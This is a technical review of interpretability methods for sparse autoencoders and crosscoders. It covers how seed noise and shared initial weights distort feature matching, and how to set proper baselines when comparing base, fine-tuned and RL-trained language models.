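SAEs agree more with each other when they are trained for longer. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents was still rising slowly at the end. A low match rate between two briefly trained SAEs may therefore reflect their short training more than the model.

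SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Suppose two latents, one in each SAE, start as the same vector, and training moves them in unrelated directions until each has a cosine of $c$ with that vector. Their cosine with each other is then about $c^2$. If $c$ is at least 0.84, the pair passes the 0.7 threshold even though the two SAEs have learned nothing in common.

Latents may well stay close to where they began. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the training loss flattens early, while decoder vectors are still near their initial values. Before training, two dictionaries match perfectly if they have the same initial weights and hardly match if they have different ones, so short training inflates the match rate in the first case and lowers it in the second.

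Some researchers have matched latents between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialized every SAE with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the positive matching results probably depend on that shared seed.

Most estimates of seed noise have the opposite limitation. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, changed the initial weights but kept the training text and its order fixed, so their match rates don't include any disagreement that a different sample or order of text would cause.

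Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on different collections of text, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Between SAEs trained on different collections, 26–59% of latents matched. For comparison, they applied the same matching to principal components, the directions in which each collection's embeddings vary most. At most 15% of these matched, with a median of 1%, so similar patterns of variation in the data can't explain most of the agreement between the SAEs.

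### The case for reproducible features

A model can still have a definite set of features when the match rate is low. Peng and colleagues assume that every embedding is a sparse, positive sum of fixed "atomic" features. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any other dictionary that describes the embeddings exactly must have more latents or use more of them at a time. They also show that, under further conditions, an SAE too small to contain every feature should recover the most common ones first.

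This implies that latents in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. The result supports the prediction, but the percentage depends on which dictionary's latents are the denominator. With one-to-one matching, at most about 3% of the latents in the largest dictionary can have a match in the 4,096-latent one.

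Song and colleagues rely on a related theorem. Suppose every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most $k$ dictionary vectors, and no two different sets of coefficients with at most $k$ nonzero entries give the same activation. If the data are varied enough, any two such dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their vectors. In artificial data with 16 true features, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs.

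The theorem doesn't guarantee this for real SAEs, which never reconstruct activations exactly. Its proof also relies on a set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, that number has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but this has to be tested by experiment.

Song and colleagues nevertheless want consistency between runs to become a standard measure of SAE quality, reported alongside reconstruction and broken down by how often latents are active. They argue that without consistency, researchers may have to interpret a new set of features after every training run. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up activation space rather than as a complete list of the model's features. These positions are compatible in practice, because a useful division is easier to build on if other researchers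 can reproduce it.

### Latents that point the same way but behave differently

Two latents with matching decoder vectors may still be active on different inputs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs with the same decoder vectors can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on the same input.

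To measure this, Nelson and colleagues matched the latents of SAEs with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, then compared which ones were active on each input. The overlap is the number of matched latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. On Pythia-160M, the results were these:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average matched cosine | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
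| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with a penalty on similar latents being active together | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

For ordinary TopK SAEs, an overlap of 0.40 means only about 23 of the 40 active latents match between runs. Allowing negative coefficients raises this to about 31, perhaps because an SAE no longer needs separate latents for a direction and its opposite. The last version is almost perfectly reproducible on one kind of artificial data, where its overlap is 0.997. On Pythia-160M it has the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest overlap, so better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make an SAE more reproducible.

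Li's translation between seeds also depended on which latents were active. The translated influences of the first SAE's active latents scored 0.85 when the second SAE could use all its latents, but only 0.47 when it could use just its own active ones. The drop was almost as large for two SAEs that shared their initial weights and differed only in the order of the training data, so different initial weights can't be the only cause.

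In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents have the same effect on the model. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer of a vision model, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

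| Vision model and dictionary | Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | Share of those pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 20% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 52% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 79% | 89% |

No pair below the threshold passed the test in these three settings. Two latents therefore had the same effect only if they matched, but between 11% and 41% of matches failed the test. The settings with fewer good matches also had SAEs with more active latents per token, as expected from the GPT-2 results.

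Li checked the test with several controls. In one, the second SAE had random decoder vectors, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. This was an easy check, because random vectors rarely point in the right direction. For a more demanding control, Li copied an SAE, kept its decoder vectors and shuffled its encoder vectors among the latents. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed. Comparing only decoder vectors can therefore make two dictionaries look identical when their latents do entirely different things.

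### Random decoders and random transformers

Researchers often judge an SAE by whether its latents have clear meanings. Korznikov and colleagues tested how informative this criterion is by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using three controls. The first froze the decoder vectors at their random initial values, the second let them move but kept their cosine similarity with those values at 0.8 or higher, and the third froze the encoder vectors at random values.

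A language model wrote an explanation for each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. For one type of SAE, these predictions were 90% accurate after full training and 88% accurate when the decoder had to stay near its random start. Even with a frozen random encoder, about 30% of latents had explanations that were more than 70% accurate. In another test, a classifier had to recognize a concept from a single latent, where guessing would be 50% accurate. It reached 70% accuracy with either a fully trained SAE or one with a frozen random decoder. Some latents will correlate with almost any concept because there are so many to choose from.

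The partly constrained decoders in the second control could still learn a great deal. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated direction that it has learned, while the best cosine expected by chance in Gemma-2-2B is only about 0.10. Fully frozen decoders did clearly worse on other tests. They explained 58% of the variance, compared with 79% for the partly constrained decoders and 85% for full training. In a test of editing facts such as which country a city is in, they scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training. Learning the decoder vectors therefore matters, even though readable explanations don't show it.

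Frozen decoders also show how a match rate can mislead. Two dictionaries with frozen decoders have practically no matching decoder vectors if they start from different seeds, but all their vectors match if they start from the same seed, even though neither dictionary has learned any directions.

An SAE can also explain most of the variance while finding almost none of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, all equally common. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents instead of fixing the number for each input, explained about 67% of the variance but matched only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other SAE types found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

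Gerasimov and colleagues randomized the model instead of the SAE, training SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents again received accurate explanations, probably because even random weights pass on information about the current word. But when the SAEs were retrained with other seeds, few latents reappeared, whereas many did with a trained GPT-2. Retraining therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which the explanations alone would not have done reliably.

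## Comparing features across stages without mistaking dictionary noise for change

Suppose an SAE trained on a base model and another trained on its fine-tuned version share 38% of their latents, while two SAEs trained on the base model from different seeds share 42%. Changing the seed alone leaves 58% of latents unmatched, so dictionary noise accounts for most of the 62% that fine-tuning appears to have replaced. These rates are hypothetical, although 42% is also the seed match rate that Paulo and Belrose measured on Pythia-160M.

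A gap of four percentage points can mean that more than 4% of features changed. If fine-tuning removed a fraction $c$ of the latents, regardless of how reproducible they were, the match rate would fall from 0.42 to $0.42(1-c)$, so a rate of 0.38 would imply $c\approx 0.10$. The match rate also doesn't reflect changes to features whose latents never reappear in a second dictionary, so fine-tuning could alter all of them without lowering it.

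### Match rates within and between models

A sound comparison needs several SAEs for each model, because the two models may have different noise levels. Suppose two SAEs trained on the original model share 42% of their latents, two trained on the fine-tuned model share 34%, and one from each model share 38%. The between-model rate equals the average of the two within-model rates, so the comparison provides no evidence of change. All the SAEs should have the same width and number of active latents, and should be trained on the same layer, texts and number of tokens.

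The gap to test is

$$G=\frac{\bar m_{BB}+\bar m_{TT}}{2}-\bar m_{BT}$$

where $\bar m_{BB}$ is the average match rate between two base dictionaries, $\bar m_{TT}$ the average between two fine-tuned ones, and $\bar m_{BT}$ the average between one of each. The researcher can test $G$ by reassigning the labels "base" and "fine-tuned", as with repeat runs of two recipes. The smallest possible p-value is again 0.10 with three dictionaries per model, and 0.03 with four.

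A low p-value shows only that these two checkpoints differ by more than dictionary noise. Conclusions about the fine-tuning recipe also require repeat fine-tuning runs, each with its own dictionaries.

### Initial weights

The within-model and between-model comparisons must treat the dictionaries' initial weights the same way. Suppose the base dictionaries start from different seeds, but each fine-tuned dictionary starts from the same weights as one of the base dictionaries. Latents that barely moved during dictionary training would then match between models but not within one. The between-model match rate could even exceed the within-model rate, which would understate the change. If instead all base dictionaries start from one seed and all fine-tuned ones from another, the shared starting weights raise only the within-model rates, which exaggerates the change.

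Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show in *Ablating Archetypes* how strongly shared initial weights can affect a result. They examined archetypal SAEs, whose developers had presented them as more reproducible than ordinary SAEs. Each decoder vector in an archetypal SAE is a weighted average of cluster centres computed from the activations. In the original experiments, every run started with the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

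Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance from each latent to its nearest counterpart in the other SAE. When two archetypal SAEs shared centres, the distance stayed at zero throughout training. When they had separate random starts, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The reported reproducibility of archetypal SAEs therefore came from the shared start, and they converged more slowly than TopK SAEs. Plotting the distance over the whole of training shows whether two dictionaries converged or started out identical.

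A large average activation can also inflate match rates. If all activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, vectors close to them have high cosines with each other whatever they represent. In Pythia-160M, the cluster centres had an average cosine of 0.36 with each other, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to 0.002. A researcher comparing stages can subtract each model's own mean, but this also removes any shift in the mean that training caused. The researcher should report that shift separately, because it often reveals the topic of a narrow fine-tune.

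### Latents that recur across seeds

Comparing only latents that recur removes much of the noise. The researcher picks one base dictionary as a reference, keeps the latents that have a match in each of several other base dictionaries, and counts how many of those also have a match in the fine-tuned dictionaries. A few seeds may be enough for this selection, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that most GPT-2 latents reappear in either nearly all runs or almost none. A latent that reappears in 5% of runs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of matching in three other runs.

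Some latents with intermediate match rates will still pass by luck. One that reappears in half of all runs has a 1 in 8 chance of passing three checks, and will then often be missing from the next dictionary. The within-model baseline should therefore come from base dictionaries that were not used in the selection. Suppose the selected latents match 96% of the time in these held-out dictionaries and 88% of the time in the fine-tuned ones. That eight-point difference is much easier to interpret than the original 62% loss. Repeating the procedure with a fine-tuned dictionary as the reference gives candidates for features that the model gained.

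The restricted check can't detect changes that involve only unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different seeds occupy much the same part of activation space, so one can check whether that region changes after fine-tuning. This involves finding the strongest directions among one base dictionary's unstable latents, then measuring how much of the unstable latents in a second base dictionary and in a fine-tuned dictionary they account for. If they account for clearly less in the fine-tuned dictionary than in the second base dictionary, the region has changed.

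Latents with similar directions can also function differently. Li recommends reporting how many matched pairs have a similar effect on the model's output, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. When the two latents come from different stages, researchers should remove both from the same model, because otherwise changes in later layers also affect the result. Li suggests screening out poor pairs by comparing their effects at the SAE's own layer before running the full output test.

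### Reusing or updating the base dictionary

Researchers can avoid the noise from training a second dictionary by applying the base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned model as well. Each latent then keeps the same direction, and only its activity can change. But the base dictionary can't add a direction for a new feature. If fine-tuning creates a feature halfway between two existing latents, both may become more active, and the new feature will look like two old ones getting stronger.

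In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this reuse on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base model and another on its instruction-tuned version, then inserted both into the instruction-tuned model. In five of the six layers tested, the two sets reconstructed the activations about equally well and had nearly the same effect on the model's loss. In the deepest, layer 27, the base SAE increased the loss much more than the SAE trained on the tuned model. Reuse would therefore have missed something in the tested layer where tuning mattered most. The agreement in the other layers doesn't rule out rare new features, because these would hardly affect averages such as explained variance and loss.

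Reusing a base SAE worked less well on Gemma 2 2B. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried this to find latents specific to the chat model, but the ones they found had no clear meaning. They suggest that the two models may differ too much for this approach, or that their SAE was too small or insufficiently trained. They report that OpenAI had successfully used a base SAE to study emergent misalignment, where the fine-tuning was much narrower.

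Another option is to keep training the dictionary as the model changes. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the SAE too. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) applies the idea to a series of pretraining checkpoints, initializing each SAE from the previous one. Latent 300 in one dictionary then corresponds to latent 300 in the next, so the latents don't need to be matched.

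Latents in the updated dictionary match those in the original partly because training started from the original. Training tends to move latents little if they already describe the activations fairly well, even if a newly trained SAE would divide the space differently. A new feature gets its own latent only if an existing one changes its role. The updated dictionary may therefore show too much continuity. It can also show change where there is none, because an SAE that hasn't fully converged keeps drifting even when the activations stay the same. To measure this drift, the researcher can continue training a copy of the original dictionary on the base model's activations for the same number of steps.

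### One dictionary for all checkpoints

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid both matching and inheritance. Their method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one dictionary on activations from all checkpoints, then freezes it and applies it to each checkpoint. The main experiment follows Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of RL on mathematics, with 13 checkpoints including the starting model. The TopK SAE has 12,288 latents, with 32 active at a time, and is trained on activations at the last token of the prompt.

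Drift is the change in a latent's average activation between the first checkpoint and the last:

$$\Delta_j=\bar a_j(\text{last})-\bar a_j(\text{first})$$

The largest drift of any latent was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13, 0.032 in layer 24 and 0.060 in layer 27, the last layer analysed. Most of the substantial change in layer 27 was in about ten latents. The latents that became stronger mainly responded to operators, paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas, while those that became weaker responded more to the content of the problems. Du and colleagues conclude that RL made a small, focused change near the output.

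"Small" is difficult to judge here for three reasons. In a separate comparison of training runs, Du and colleagues list drifts of up to 0.81 for individual latents, far above the stated maximum of 0.060. The two analyses evidently use different scales. The dictionary leaves 52–54% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and any change in that part goes unmeasured. A latent's average activation can also stay the same even if the latent becomes active on completely different prompts.

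The sets of active latents changed more than the averages suggest. Their overlap with the starting model (latents active in both divided by latents active in at least one) fell from 1 to 0.716. If this is an average over prompts, about 27 of the 32 active latents stayed the same. Some of the turnover may be trivial, since a TopK SAE drops the latent in 32nd place when another slightly overtakes it. Adding random noise of the same size as the real activation change would show how much turnover to expect from such swaps alone.

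Three controls with random choices accompany the results:

| Test | Result | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Add the strengthened directions to the starting model | Accuracy in the required answer format rises from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL | Random directions produce no such peak |
| Remove a set of latents linked to arithmetic from the RL model | GSM8K accuracy, ignoring format, falls from 35.8% to 24.2% | Random sets of equal size have almost no effect |
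| Compare the most strengthened directions across types of sparse SAE | Cosine of about 0.30 | Cosine of about 0.05 |

The first two controls are good evidence that the chosen latents influence the model in particular ways. They provide little evidence about the amount of drift, because random directions don't show how far the same latents would have moved under different training. The third result is above chance, but a cosine of 0.30 is far below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Different SAEs therefore show that formatting became stronger, but their individual latents don't match closely.

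Du and colleagues also compared drift across four RL algorithms. The rank correlation of drift across all latents was positive for every pair of algorithms and averaged 0.42, so part of the change is reproducible. But all the runs used a reward that required a particular answer format, and telling whether the drift was specific to that reward would require matched training on something else. Adding worked examples to the prompt, without any training, shifted the latents in a pattern that correlated with RL drift at 0.46, about as strongly as the RL algorithms' drifts correlated with each other.

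A pooled dictionary tends to be biased towards features shared by all checkpoints. If each of the 13 checkpoints supplies equal data, a feature that exists only in the last one appears in at most a thirteenth of the sample, so an SAE with a limited number of latents will tend to leave it out. Because the dictionary's directions are fixed, a feature that gradually rotates during training appears as one latent weakening while another strengthens. Training the pooled SAE from several seeds would show which of these apparent changes depend on the dictionary, but wouldn't remove this bias.

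### False model-specific latents in crosscoders

A crosscoder also trains on both models at once, but gives each latent a separate direction for each model. Minder and colleagues label latents by comparing the lengths of these directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

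They call a latent base-only if the value is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. In a chat-only latent, the base model's direction can thus be up to a fifth as long as the chat model's. These labels can be wrong because the original training loss can shorten a direction for reasons other than the model lacking the concept.

That loss includes an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two lengths. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, and the penalty has weight $\lambda$. If no other latents interfere, the crosscoder chooses the reconstructed strength $s$ in each model to minimize

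$$(a-s)^2+\lambda s,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\max\!\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2},\,0\right)$$

where $a$ is the true strength. With $\lambda=0.6$, the reconstructed strength is 0.7 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The concept is present in both, but its latent is chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with a direction of length 1 for each model has a penalty of 2 per unit of activation. The crosscoder could instead use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together, each with one direction of length 1. The penalty is again 2, so the L1 term doesn't favour the correct description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents pointing in the same direction.

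The same two models can seem to have thousands of exclusive features or none, depending on how the penalty combines the lengths of each latent's base and chat directions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a penalty on the joint length, $\sqrt{\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}$, produces no exclusive latents. When one direction is already short, shortening it further barely reduces the joint length, so the penalty does little to push it to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the original crosscoder studies do not estimate what fraction of the exclusive latents came from the training objective.

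### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to check whether a chat-only latent is also present in the base model. It takes the latent's activations $f_j$ and its chat direction, then finds the multiple $\beta$ that best explains some target $y$:

$$\beta=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-y_i\big\rVert^2$$

The target for detecting shrinkage is the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. For the chat model, the target also includes the latent's own contribution. In the example above, the base model's target contains the concept at strength 0.25, and the chat model's target contains it at strength 1. The ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's is therefore 0.25, which is the concept's true relative strength. A concept absent from the base model would give a ratio of zero.

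To detect decoupling, Minder and colleagues use the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model as the target. The ratio is high if other latents rebuild the same concept in the base model. Some overlap is normal even for truly chat-specific latents, so they use the shared latents for calibration. They count a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions.

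They applied the method to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most failed the test. The latents' error ratios reached about 0.5, and their reconstruction ratios overlapped considerably with those of shared latents. Counting chat-only latents by length would have greatly overstated how many new concepts chat training had added.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length. The concept in the example would keep a base direction a quarter as long as its chat direction. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents use two of the limited places where one would do. Both crosscoders had about 100 active latents on average. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents by length, but most of them passed the test. Of its 3,176 most chat-specific latents, more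 passed at every threshold than in the L1 crosscoder.

A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK is still biased toward shared latents. A shared latent improves the reconstruction of two models while using one place in the dictionary, so a model-specific latent must be unusually useful to be learned. Dumas and colleagues therefore also trained an SAE directly on the difference between chat and base activations. To compare the two methods, they fed base activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. Adding the crosscoder's estimate of the activation difference to the base activations closed 60% of this gap, while adding the difference SAE's estimate closed 88%.

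A difference SAE is more sensitive to small changes, but it will also fit latents to differences that arise between any two training runs. A matched control is needed to tell whether these latents reflect the content of the fine-tuning or fine-tuning in general.

### Equal numbers of exclusive latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in a fine-tuned model and its parent. If fine-tuning mostly added features, one would expect more in the fine-tuned model. Their examples include two small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, a base model and one fine-tuned to be helpful. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar in content. For instance, both models had some that responded to chatbot behaviour.

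Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reproduce the symmetry in the numbers of exclusive latents with artificial activations whose shared and exclusive features they knew. There, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so the crosscoder doesn't produce equal numbers automatically. Leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but didn't make the two sides less equal. An open replication by other researchers didn't show the symmetry, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect it comes from details of their own models or training setup.

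One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a feature is active. A base model may represent refusal when it reads a refusal, while the fine-tuned model may already do so when it reads the harmful request. A crosscoder latent has a single activation for both models, so it can't describe both patterns well, and the crosscoder may instead learn one exclusive latent per model. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made the artificial features active at different times in the two models, they did get equal numbers of exclusive latents. If this explanation is right, the exclusive latents reflect a real change, but neither model has gained or lost a concept.

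The exclusive latents were also active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The same pattern appeared in the artificial data only when the dictionary had little spare capacity, as with 1,024 latents for 700 true features but not with 4,096 latents for 450. Reserving some latents for shared features and penalizing them less made the remaining exclusive latents easier to interpret, but the two models still had equal numbers of them. A count of exclusive latents in the fine-tuned model should therefore always appear next to the count for its parent.

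### Are identical copies too easy a test?

*Delta-Crosscoder* is one of the few studies to run a null test of the dictionary method itself. The method is designed to detect the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning. It reserves 80% of its latents for differences between the models and adds a loss term that trains these latents to predict the activation difference. Because this design could produce false differences, the study also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

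No false differences appeared. All the reserved latents had length ratios between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, so the two lengths never differed by more than about 3%. None of them passed the further checks, which include adding a latent's direction to the model and looking for a consistent effect on its answers.

However, this null case is very easy for the method. Identical copies produce identical activations for the same text, so the difference that the extra loss term tries to predict is exactly zero. Both sets of directions learn to reconstruct the same data, and training makes them more alike. Some training examples pair activations from different texts, but these also have the same distribution in both copies. The narrow range around 0.5 therefore shows that the method doesn't create differences between identical models, but this test doesn't measure how the method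 responds to small differences unrelated to the behaviour under study.

Identical copies are a harder test for some other methods. An L1 crosscoder could still split shared concepts through decoupling. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a design that reserves some latents for each model and prevents them from describing the other. These latents would be exclusive by construction even if the models were identical, so only their effect on behaviour could show whether they are meaningful. On artificial data, this design found more of the truly exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives.

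Even for an L1 crosscoder, comparing identical copies of a model can't reveal shrinkage, because shrinkage requires a concept to be stronger in one model than in the other. Harmless fine-tuning produces such differences.

| Models compared | What differs | False conclusions the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | Nothing | Differences created by the dictionary alone |
| Two repeat runs of a harmless fine-tune | Random effects of training | Rerun noise or shrinkage mistaken for a specific change |
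| A base model and a harmless fine-tune of it | Everything that ordinary fine-tuning changes | General effects of fine-tuning mistaken for effects of the content |

For a study that compares a base model with a narrow fine-tune, the last row is the closest match, with the harmless run as the matched control. This comparison will almost certainly produce a wider range than 0.492–0.506, because Zolfaghari's classifier distinguished even harmless fine-tunes almost perfectly. Suppose the most extreme latent in such a comparison has a value of 0.62. A latent at 0.58 would then reflect a difference that identical copies don't produce, but it would take a value beyond 0.62, such as 0.75, to be evidence of the behaviour under study.

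The further checks in *Delta-Crosscoder* reduce the risk of false discoveries. For each of ten fine-tuned models, the researchers selected the three reserved latents at the high end of the range and tested whether adding or subtracting their directions changed the relevant behaviour. In most cases only the top latent had a clear effect. The study reports a false-positive rate of 0% because the method found at least one working latent for all ten models. This figure doesn't measure false discoveries, because failing to find a working latent would have been a miss.

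Applying the same selection and steering to harmless fine-tunes would provide a baseline for their effects. As with the best of many layer pairs, each harmless comparison should contribute its most extreme value to the baseline. Each comparison needs a new fine-tuned model and a new crosscoder, so getting the 19 null values required for a p-value of 0.05 would take a lot of compute. Even two or three would give a more realistic threshold than comparing identical copies.

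## Published claims about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, set against baselines

Four studies provide much of the evidence that RL leaves a model's internals largely intact while other training reshapes them. They measure neighbourhood similarity, CKA, crosscoder latents and the attention heads that a task depends on, and in each study RL changed the model less than the other training did. But none of their main analyses includes repeat runs or a matched control, so readers have little basis for judging the size of the RL change.

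### The scores of 0.94 and 0.56

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with both SFT and RL for each task. To compare internals, they took SFT and RL models with similar accuracy on the new task, ran them and the base model on random Wikipedia paragraphs, and computed the CKNNA between each trained model and the base model. It was 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT.

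Shenfeld and colleagues don't state which task these models had learned, which layer they measured, how many paragraphs they used or how many neighbours they counted, so other researchers can't reconstruct the chance level. The study also has no shuffled scores, repeat runs or matched control for its CKNNA measurement. Shenfeld and colleagues had already trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes. Computing CKNNA for all of them would have shown roughly how much it varies within each method, without further training.

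Seed noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The scores support the conclusion that, at similar accuracy, SFT moved these models further from the base than RL did, as measured on Wikipedia text. Without a matched control, they don't show that the RL change was small.

Shenfeld and colleagues also suggest that the shift in representations shows up as forgetting, but their toy experiment weakens the case for this link. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. How far its activations moved explained 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, while KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far the output probabilities moved, explained 96%. These activation distances aren't CKNNA scores, but the result is a reason not to treat a similarity score as a measure of lost ability.

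### What comparing two methods controls for

Comparing two methods avoids some problems even without a null baseline. Both scores come from the same starting model, inputs, layer and code, so a factor that raises both equally can't explain why one is higher. Matching accuracy also rules out the explanation that the SFT model simply learned more of the task. But the two methods can still differ in the size of their weight updates and in who wrote the training answers.

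RL uses the model's own answers, but the SFT answers in Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics and science experiments came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, two other models. Several of their experiments suggest that this difference matters more than the training algorithm:

| Training | Source of answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT in the toy experiment | An RL-trained network | Same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL |
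| SFT in the toy experiment | Correct labels chosen to stay close to the starting network's outputs | Less forgetting than RL |
| Training on correct answers only, science questions | The model itself | Similar to full RL |
| Training with right and wrong answers, science questions | Other models | Similar to SFT |

The preservation credited to RL may therefore come largely from training a model on its own outputs. However, these experiments measured forgetting and output probabilities rather than internal representations. Nobody has reported whether SFT on an RL model's answers would also raise the CKNNA score from 0.56 to 0.94.

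SFT and RL also differ in how much they change behaviour. Elcock and colleagues compared them on 60 pairs of a model and a behavioural measure, using an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. SFT shifted behaviour in 18 pairs and left it equivalent to the starting model's in 32, while RL shifted it in three and left it equivalent in 47. The test was undecided on ten pairs for each method. Across checkpoints, the change in a concept's internal separation also correlated with the change in the related behaviour, with absolute coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95. Part of that correlation may come from pooling checkpoints from different methods, but it is consistent with RL changing the internals less because it changes behaviour less.

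### CKA after mid-training and after RL

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared RL with mid-training instead of SFT. Their mid-training used about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text. They then averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of 200 texts and computed linear CKA between stages. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the results were these:

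| Model | CKA between base and mid-trained model | Lowest CKA between mid-trained and RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 0.63 (last layer) | 0.9997 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.78 (most changed layer) | 0.9996 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 0.41 (layer 48) | 0.9993 |

The effect of mid-training depended on the inputs. Granite's last layer scored 0.63 on mathematics problems but 0.89 on Wikipedia and general web text. RL showed the same tendency on a much smaller scale. Its lowest scores on Wikipedia were all 0.9999, and the shortfall from 1 was three to seven times larger on mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues measured similarity only on Wikipedia, which is suitable for studying forgetting but may understate how much training changed the way the model processes the new task.

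Runwal and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of the 200 texts and recomputed CKA. The scores after RL had a standard deviation of at most 0.0001, so the choice of texts hardly matters, but this doesn't measure how much another RL run would differ. Their main analysis also lacks shuffled scores, which could be high with 200 inputs. In a layer of width 4,096 whose directions all vary equally, unrelated representations would score about 0.95. Nemotron's score of 0.41 shows that real activations are far from that case, but we can't tell from it how much of the score is due to chance.

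The larger problem is that the two stages used very different learning rates and step counts. Mid-training ran for 25,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00005, and RL for 1,000 steps at 0.0000005. If movement is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps, as it roughly was in Altaf's runs, mid-training should move the weights $100\times\sqrt{25}=500$ times as far. The measured ratios were about 580 for Granite and 370 for Nemotron. The learning rates and step counts can therefore explain the difference in update size without any special property of RL. The RL recipe also penalized moving away from a reference model.

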